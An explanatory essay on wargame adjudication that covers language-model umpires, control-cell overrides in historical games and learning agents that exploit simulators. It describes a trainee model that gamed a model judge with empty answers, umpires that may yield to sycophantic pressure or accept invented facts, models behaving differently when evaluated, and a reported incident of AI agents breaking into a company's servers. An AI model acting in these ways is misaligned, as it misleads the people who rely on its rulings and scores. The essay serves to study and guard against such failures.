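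*From Strategy to Code* (2025), by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, describes a more direct test of adjudication that the centre ran in three phases on 28 November 2025. Language models first played a whole game by themselves, and produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. They then helped human players, and were better at explaining the rules than at carrying them out. When the staff supplied the rules in a structured format, the models followed them much more closely. The centre published no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The first phase is still a warning, because someone who reads only a convincing account of a battle may not notice that it breaks the rules.

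Other projects use language models without making them umpires. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) tested whether a model could do an analyst's job of writing a plan, coding it into a combat simulation called AFSIM and studying the output. The simulation still determined the outcome. The laboratory's new GenWar Lab will let players work directly with such simulations and may run games with AI on both sides, according to Army Times' *New lab offers generative AI for defense wargaming* (2025). *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluated a model as the opponent in a NATO crisis in the Arctic.

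Speed is a large part of the appeal. Small Wars Journal reports second-hand that AI cut adjudication in some US Air Force exercises from hours to minutes. There is much less research on whether the rulings are good. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames, only eight of which involved games where both the players and the umpire could answer freely.

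### How a player might win the argument

If Red orders three platoons to attack across the field and the model rules that the attack fails, Red might next write that three veteran platoons will cross in the morning fog before the shaken defenders can react. The order now claims that the platoons are veterans, that there is fog and that the defenders are shaken, though the scenario may mention none of this. A careful human umpire would question these claims. A model might include them in the story, especially if it has been told to combine the players' plans but hasn't been told to check them.

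*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites research by Zheng and colleagues, who found that models used as judges tend to favour long answers and their own writing. If these biases apply to wargames, Red might also gain an advantage by writing longer orders or by having the umpire's own model draft them.

If that fails, Red can argue with the umpire, since some open-ended games let players negotiate a result after the umpire has proposed it. Prussian umpires sometimes gave way to officers of higher rank, but a language model may give way to anyone who keeps objecting, because models tend to agree with the person they are talking to. Matlin and colleagues warn that this tendency, called sycophancy, could hide weaknesses in a plan and wrongly confirm what the planners already believe.

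There appears to be no documented case of players manipulating a language model umpire in a military game. Matlin and colleagues report none, but there are so few studies of such games that the lack of reports is weak evidence that it does not happen.

### Full marks for an empty answer

The best evidence that a model judge is easy to fool comes from a different task. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training one language model by reinforcement learning while another judged its answers. The judge received a question, the correct answer and the trainee's response, and marked the response right or wrong. The trainee earned one point for a response marked right and nothing otherwise.

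The training collapsed. The trainee began to write very short responses such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution after them, and the judge kept accepting them.

The team then tried ten empty responses on several judges. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the failed training run, accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time. Llama 3 70B accepted it 73% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, o1 3.4% and Claude 4 0.5%. Qwen also accepted a single colon almost half the time.

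These rates determine what a trainee will learn. If a judge accepts an empty answer 67% of the time, a trainee scores higher by answering honestly only if it can get over two-thirds of the questions right. At a rate of 0.5%, honest answers score higher for a trainee with almost any real ability. But a trainee can settle on whichever phrase works best, and for Claude 4 on these questions, the best of the ten succeeded 4.1% of the time.

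Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by training new judges on 20,000 additional examples that contained only an opening sentence and were all marked as wrong. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote are common remedies, but neither worked reliably. Removing the question from the judge's instructions helped considerably, but a wargame umpire can hardly rule without knowing the scenario.

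Wargame staff would notice if a player submitted a colon as an order, and the newer judges in the test were much harder to fool. However, these judges had the correct answer in front of them and still made mistakes, while a wargame umpire has no correct answer to compare with an order. The trainee also found its trick without anyone suggesting it, so a learning agent that played thousands of games against a model umpire might discover phrases that the umpire rewards for no good reason.

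### The same order, ruled on twice

Epstein tested model umpires in a game, although the players followed a script. The exercise covered the aftermath of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Seven roles, including the laboratory, a regulator and the investigators, submitted written actions over six turns. Each action came with an estimate of its chance of success and lists of reasons for and against it. The umpire turned these into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determined whether the action succeeded.

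In the original games a formula set the target. A player who claimed a 60% chance needed to roll nine or more, which is exactly a 60% chance. Each reason in favour beyond the number against then added one to the roll, up to a maximum of three. (The formula also made an adjustment for resources.)

A player could easily exploit this formula by claiming a 90% chance for any action and listing three more reasons for it than against it. He would then succeed on every roll except a one, or 95% of the time, however foolish the action was.

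Epstein took 378 actions from nine games and had language models rule on them again, keeping the original die rolls. Some umpires could only adjust the formula's result, while others set the target themselves. The freer umpires relied less on the players' claims. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation between the claimed odds and the difficulty it set was −0.93 when it adjusted the formula and −0.31 when it ruled freely. At −1, the difficulty would follow the claim exactly. A model that rules freely is therefore probably harder to influence with an inflated number. It might still accept a fog that a player invented, and Epstein did not test orders written to mislead.

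The freer umpires were also less consistent. Epstein had two models rule on the same actions again and counted how often an action that had succeeded now failed, or the reverse:

| Umpire | Adjusting the formula | Ruling freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

If a model gives an action a 60% chance of success in one run and 75% in the next, the outcome changes only when the die lands on one of the three numbers in between, which happens 15% of the time. The 15.9% in the table therefore suggests that Opus's estimates of the same action's chances differed by about 16 percentage points on average between runs.

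The share of outcomes that changed was only about three percentage points higher when one company's model was swapped for another's than when the same model was run again, and nine games are too few to be sure that difference is real.

The models' output did not help identify unreliable rulings. Epstein also used a panel of four models from different companies and took the median of their estimates. Wide disagreement within the panel did not predict which outcomes would differ from the formula's. None of the panel's 1,511 individual rulings had confidence low enough to count as "not sure".

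Some of the exercise's conclusions depended on these unstable rulings. In six of the nine original games, a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work. With model umpires, this happened in six to nine games, and the number changed whenever Epstein reran the same model. That finding depended on only 15 rulings. Another finding, which depended on 190, held in all nine games under every umpire, except in one repeat run, where it held in eight.

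Epstein was testing his own organisation's software, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. No human umpires ruled on the same actions, so nobody knows whether people would have been more consistent. A consistent judge can also still be manipulated, for example if it accepts a colon as the right answer every time.

### When the organisers write the umpire's instructions

The organisers can influence all of the umpire's rulings at once, while a player has to argue for each order separately. Matlin and colleagues point out that telling a model to be a "helpful assistant" or a "skeptical critic" can change its behaviour significantly, and that someone could use this to get the results they want. A sponsor could favour Blue without demanding a victory by describing its new missile as highly reliable in the scenario, and the umpire might then rule that it usually hits.

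No published study appears to have measured how far a slanted instruction would shift a model umpire's rulings. The nearest evidence comes from Snow Globe, where Hogan and Brennen changed the instructions to the models playing the two leaders. They ran the crisis 20 times with each combination of instructions. When both leaders had orders to avoid war at all costs, fighting broke out once. When only Crimsonia's leader was willing to start a war, it broke out four times, and when both were willing, 14 times.

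Chance could easily explain the difference between one war and four, but not the difference between one and 14. A sentence or two of instructions can therefore change how most games end. But the test does not show how easily an umpire would take sides, because players are supposed to pursue the goals in their instructions, and the umpire's instructions never changed.

Even a slight bias could matter. On Epstein's 20-sided die, one extra point raises an action's chance of success by five percentage points. If a Blue plan needs five successful actions in a row and each has a 60% chance, the plan works 7.8% of the time. At 65% each, it works 11.6% of the time, about one and a half times as often. Nobody could detect a five-point bias in a single ruling by a model whose estimates vary by about 16 points. Over hundreds of rulings, the random variation would largely average out, but the bias would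 remain.

The overall success rate would not necessarily reveal an umpire's bias toward one side. Epstein's panel changed 40 of the formula's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total number of successes rose by only eight. A biased umpire could turn ten Blue failures into successes and ten Red successes into failures without changing the total.

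Human control cells have to keep intervening to get the result they want. In Millennium Challenge, the control cell sent messages that Van Riper could copy into his report. A sentence in a model's instructions has the same effect without further intervention, so the players may never suspect it. But anyone who has the instructions can delete the sentence and rerun the game with the same opening moves, whereas nobody could remove Ugaki's loyalty to his commander and rerun his game.

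Outsiders also need to know who might have wanted a particular result. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that it is not always clear who funds a wargame. A language model can also distort a game whose sponsor is neutral. Matlin and colleagues cite research in which language models tended to escalate diplomatic and military crises, and warn that models lose track of events in long games.

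Their recommendations include comparing the model with human experts or a simple rule-based program, and trying several models on the same scenario. They also suggest rewording the model's input without changing its meaning, to see whether its answer changes. This would be a good test of Red's charge. Organisers could write two versions of the order with the same facts, one in plain language and one in more confident language. They would have to submit each version many times, because Epstein's results show that a ruling can change even when the wording does not.

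Matlin and colleagues also want models to state how confident they are, so that people know which rulings to check. Epstein's panel suggests this may not help much. Tests before the game have another weakness, because language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them and may behave differently in the game.

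## How organisers can intervene without spoiling the evidence

Every control cell intervenes sometimes. Umpires correct mistakes, refuse absurd orders and skip a quiet week so that the players can get to the battle. An intervention does harm when it erases what would otherwise have happened, or when analysts treat the changed result as something the players achieved.

### When an override is justified

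An error in the model is one good reason to override a result. The staff have to demonstrate the error by pointing to a rule and to evidence about real equipment that contradicts it. Rubel's colleagues could do this once they had found the outdated figure for Blue's aircraft at night. The staff should then correct the rule for both sides and for the rest of the game. In the Midway wargame, by contrast, Ugaki reduced the result of one dice throw and apparently did not change the table used to calculate it. It also helps to ask whether the staff would make the same correction if it hurt the side they favour.

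Umpires can also refuse an impossible move, such as marching infantry 200 kilometres in an afternoon. They should be able to name the limit that the move breaks, because people easily call a move impossible when it is only unexpected. The player should then get to choose another order. If the umpires count the impossible order as a failure, the result may show only that the player misunderstood the rules.

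Sometimes a result is sound but stops the game from reaching events that the organisers want to study. General Kernan refloated the fleet in Millennium Challenge for this reason. Continuing the game does not make the original result less accurate, so it remains the game's finding about that battle.

A freak throw of the dice is harder to classify, because the dice worked as intended and unlikely things do happen in war. If the staff want to see a more typical outcome, they can play that too and keep both results.

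### The German landing at Sandhurst

In 1974 Paddy Griffith, a historian at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, ran a weekend wargame about the invasion of Britain that Germany planned for September 1940 but never launched. He organised it with the Daily Telegraph, and the players and umpires included British and German veterans. Six umpires handled routine orders and referred disputes to a panel of senior officers from both countries, including the German fighter commander Adolf Galland.

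Griffith wanted to study an invasion, so he needed the German players to launch one even though their air force had not won control of the air. Before the weekend, a computer simulated more fighting over southern England and calculated each side's losses, as well as the inflated number of victories that German pilots would have claimed. The German players received the inflated figures, which gave them reason to think that the Royal Air Force was nearly finished. Griffith got the game to the stage he wanted by changing what the German players believed, without awarding them a victory in the air.

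More detailed accounts do not support the better-known story that he also held back the Royal Navy. According to We Are The Mighty, the rules barred the Navy from opposing the landings because otherwise the British always destroyed the invasion before it reached the shore. In StrategyPage's *Wargaming Seelöwe*, however, German minefields and light warships kept the Navy from intervening forcefully against the first wave. A contributor to the forum thread *Operation Sea Lion (1974 Sandhurst Wargame)* compared later summaries with the Telegraph's report of May 1974. By his account, British torpedo boats sank 20 barges during the crossing, and several destroyers hit mines while racing to intercept the invasion fleet.

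A complete ban would have kept those ships out of the fight. The scenario does seem to have assumed that many warships had to steam south from bases as far away as Scotland, which would have delayed them without any ruling during play. The story may have begun with that assumption. The umpires' instructions could settle the question. They are included in a book about the game, according to its announcement, *The Game that Launched Academic Wargaming* (2021).

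About 90,000 German troops landed, but the Germans could not supply them and had to evacuate. Only about 15,000 or 16,000 got away, and the umpires agreed that the invasion had failed. That conclusion holds up well even if the organisers helped the Germans across the Channel, because they would presumably have lost without help too. The casualty figures would be less reliable in that case, since a fleet that turned back halfway might have lost far fewer men.

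The map helped the other side because it showed only the coast of south-east England. Griffith complained that the British players could see at once that the landing would come in Kent. They could ignore German diversions elsewhere, and they used two days of bad weather to move four more divisions. The forum contributor writes that the Telegraph added the map without Griffith's approval. The map makes the German defeat less convincing, although StrategyPage notes that the British never had to use their main mobile reserve.

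As far as the retellings show, nobody has published a complete log of the game, so readers have to rely on accounts that conflict. StrategyPage describes a battle on 24 September in which British destroyers wrecked the convoy carrying the second wave, and calls it the decisive action of the campaign. The forum contributor says that in the Telegraph's report the second wave never sailed. He traces the popular version to *Sealion*, a novel that Richard Cox based on the game. He is anonymous, and his comparison needs checking against the original magazine. If he is right, part of what many readers have learned about the game's result was added by a novelist.

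Later researchers can still study the assumptions the organisers had to make. In a thesis on the same invasion, Bura set up two scenarios, one in which Germany had won the air battle narrowly and one in which it had won by a large margin. In wargames of the preparations, the Germans laid about 20% of their planned minefields after the narrow win and 75% after the larger one. Bura then simulated the crossing with the Royal Navy trying to sink the transports. Readers who doubt that Germany could have won in the air can see which results depend on that assumption.

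### Who asks for the change

Umpires do not always make these decisions freely. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (2014), Downes-Martin, a professor at the Naval War College, argues that three "witches" have the rank to change a game but usually lack the skill to foresee the effects. They are the game director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. Officers who once designed wargames well may since have spent years managing people instead.

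Downes-Martin once watched a senior officer and the sponsor's representative force changes on a director in the middle of a major game. The analysts could not compare play before and after the changes, and they lost information the sponsor needed. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team of players redesigned the rules during play. Downes-Martin gives no names or dates, so outsiders cannot check these stories, but he was describing his own profession's failures to its members.

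Downes-Martin recommends that the director interview the sponsor in person before designing anything. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why he wants it, why he does not have it already, and when he will leave his post. The answers go into a paper of one to three pages, which the sponsor signs or corrects. Downes-Martin had learned not to rely on the staff for these answers. Staff once told him their chief's highest priority, and the chief flatly contradicted them when they all met.

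The signed paper also makes it harder to abuse the excuse that the game had to reach a later stage. The control cell has a reason to restore the landing ships in August if the sponsor wrote in March that he wanted to study a landing, but not if he wrote that he wanted to know whether the fleet could survive near the coast.

When a superior insists on a change anyway, Downes-Martin wants the director to explain the likely damage and to record the change's source and effect in the game's report. If the director's own chain of command then gives a direct order, the director carries it out. This will not stop a determined admiral, but readers of the report will know what the admiral did.

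### A log, a series and an inspector

In his essay in the volume by Weuve and colleagues, Rubel wants umpires to log the major assumptions behind their rulings, because senior readers of a report usually cannot tell which results depend on those assumptions. Downes-Martin's list of wargame failures, in the same volume, includes "undocumented controller hand-waving".

Rubel's second proposal is meant to stop directors from skipping ahead when they run out of time. He suggests that an institution plan several games together, so that one can stop before meeting all its objectives and the next can continue from there. In *Gaming the System* (2016), Pettyjohn and Shlapak, who directed wargaming at the RAND Corporation, also favour a series. They argue that it relieves each game of the pressure to produce a big idea, and that using different players can show whether a finding holds up.

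A series of games helps only if someone acts on the early results. Anderson and Dilegge write in War on the Rocks that the organisers of Millennium Challenge ignored a rehearsal with a thinking Red team under Van Riper, which should have warned them what to expect.

Anderson and Dilegge's first rule is never to combine a discussion-based wargame, an experiment and a live exercise, because each needs the control cell to do something different. In an experiment the staff should leave the result alone and repeat the test under the same conditions. In an exercise they have to keep thousands of people busy practising set procedures. In a wargame they should follow the players' decisions wherever they lead. In 2002 the paratroopers' timetable determined how much freedom Red could have, and separating the events would have removed that conflict. Anderson and Dilegge also want to keep the people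 who invented a concept out of the control cell and the analysis.

None of this works well if the sponsor wants a particular answer. Rubel doubted that anyone could solve the problem while careers and large weapons programmes were at stake, so he proposed a "wargaming inspector general", created by the Defense Department or by Congress, to observe the major games and report on them. Nobody appears to have created one. By 2016 the Pentagon had set up a central store of wargame results and was forming a group to connect games with senior leaders' priorities, but neither provides an outsider to watch the control cell.

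Pettyjohn and Shlapak warned that under this sort of scrutiny, with every result going to the top, players may hesitate to criticise existing plans and organisers may exaggerate their findings. Most professional games already promise players that nobody will quote them by name. An inspector could respect that promise by examining the rulings instead of the players' opinions. The log would include the name of any umpire or sponsor who changed a result, but not the name of the officer who lost the battle.

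### Keeping both results

These proposals can be combined into one procedure. The control cell records the result that the rules or the model produced, the ruling that replaced it, who made the change, and why. Play continues from the ruling as a separate branch of the game, and the analysts draw no conclusion that would not hold if the change were undone.

The two changes in the Midway game show what such a log might contain. No record of Ugaki's own reasons survives, so those given here are later writers' suggestions.

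| | Attack on the carriers | Kaga's return |
|---|---|---|
| Result under the rules | Nine hits; Akagi and Kaga sink | Kaga is lost |
| Ruling | Three hits; Kaga sinks and Akagi is slightly damaged | Kaga rejoins the fleet |
| Changed by | Ugaki | Presumably Ugaki |
| Possible reason | The dice made the bombers too accurate | Later operations needed the ship |
| Next step | Correct the table and throw again | Continue as a separate branch |
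| Conclusion to avoid | Akagi would survive an air attack | Japan could take Midway and still have Kaga for Fiji |

Throwing the dice again after correcting the odds matters because an umpire who picks three hits himself is choosing the outcome instead of fixing the rule.

The staff cannot play every branch, because accepting or rejecting each of ten overrides gives 1,024 possible games. They can continue with one branch and save the position at each intervention, so that somebody can go back if an important conclusion turns out to depend on that intervention. They should also log any skipped time.

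Original results are also worth keeping because errors often come to light years later. After ten years of research, Curry found in *Professional Wargaming* (2020) that many professional games contained major errors, though he still considers such games invaluable. The Sandhurst designers worked before the government released information about some 28,000 pillboxes, coastal batteries and other defences in southern England. Someone with a saved position and a list of assumptions, rather than only the final result, could add these defences and replay the landing without starting from nothing.

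Griffith was more pessimistic about games meant to predict the future. In notes from 1974, quoted in Rocky Mountain Navy's *Paddy Griffith’s Reflections on #Wargames* (2022), he wrote that their results "should never be relied upon". He thought historical games could show students of a campaign some of the factors that written accounts left out. A careful log does not answer his objection to predictive games, because even if the log shows that a conclusion follows from the game, the game may be a poor picture of the next war.

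### Time and live troops

The obvious objection is that control cells have no time for this. Umpires already fall behind in large games, players' time is expensive, and organisers cannot keep thousands of troops waiting while staff argue about a missile.

Most of the procedure takes little time, however. If a two-week game has 100 major overrides and each takes three minutes to log, the log takes five hours of work. In 2002, recording the full losses before refloating the ships would not have delayed the paratroopers.

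Playing the other branch costs money, but it seldom needs the troops. In Millennium Challenge, the simulation staff could have rerun Red's missile attack after everyone else had gone home. A few players would have had to return or send substitutes, but this would probably have cost little compared with the $250 million spent on the exercise.

Short postings make it harder to fund a series of games. Anderson and Dilegge want a major game to belong to a programme lasting at least a year, but Downes-Martin points out that most senior officers hold a post for only a year or two, and may commission a game a few months before they leave. A sponsor who is about to leave has little reason to pay for a second game whose results will go to his successor. This is a good argument for giving the gaming organisation its own budget. Downes-Martin recommends the same thing for a different reason, to stop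 the sponsor from using money to control the director.

If the organisers have no time or money for a second run, they can still claim less for the results. Rubel's comment that "garbage on schedule is still garbage" referred to games that cut corners to finish on time.

### The same rules for a learning agent

A learning agent cannot read the log and discount a result that the staff arranged, so organisers should decide what happens to the score based on the reason for each override.

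If the override corrects a demonstrated error, developers should change the simulator and retrain the agent, or at least recalculate the affected scores. They can usually deal with an impossible move by making the simulator reject it, so the agent has to choose another. Foerster's team did much the same when it redrew the boundary in StarCraft.

An override made only to keep the game going should not affect the score. Suppose an agent loses its carriers on the first morning and the control cell restores them so the human players can continue. Reinforcement learning gives earlier actions some of the credit for later rewards in the same game, so a victory on the last day would make the agent more likely to repeat the reckless opening. The developers can prevent this by recording a defeat when the carriers sink and treating the rest as a new game that starts with a full fleet. The agent still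 gets practice from the later battle.

Developers should also test the finished agent under a second adjudicator that was not used in its training. An agent that wins 95% of its battles in one simulator and 20% in another has probably learned about the first simulator rather than about war. The comparison does not show which program is wrong, so someone still has to examine the rule that causes the difference. The test also doesn't help much if both programs share old code, because an error like the one in the Rand system could be in both and go undetected.

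The second adjudicator also becomes a weaker check each time a team uses it to choose between agents. If the team trains 50 agents and keeps whichever does best in the second simulator, it is selecting for agents that exploit that simulator's flaws too. The team needs to save that simulator for the final test or find a third.

Experts then have to watch some of the wins. One way to find suspicious ones is to stop a recorded battle halfway and ask an experienced officer who will win. Experts should study the battles where the officer is confident and wrong, since each contains either a good idea or a flaw in the program. They should also watch some ordinary wins, picked at random, because an exploit may not look surprising. If an agent uses an exploit in 5% of its wins, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. If it uses the exploit in only 1%, the chance falls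 to 45%, and the expert still has to recognise it.

People have tried several of these steps separately. METR published a separate estimate for each way of counting cheating, Epstein had other umpires rule on the same actions, and researchers have repaired simulators after watching agents exploit them. No published military project appears to have combined them all. The X-62A flights came close to the most demanding independent test, because a real aircraft does not have a simulator's errors. However, the results against human pilots remain secret.
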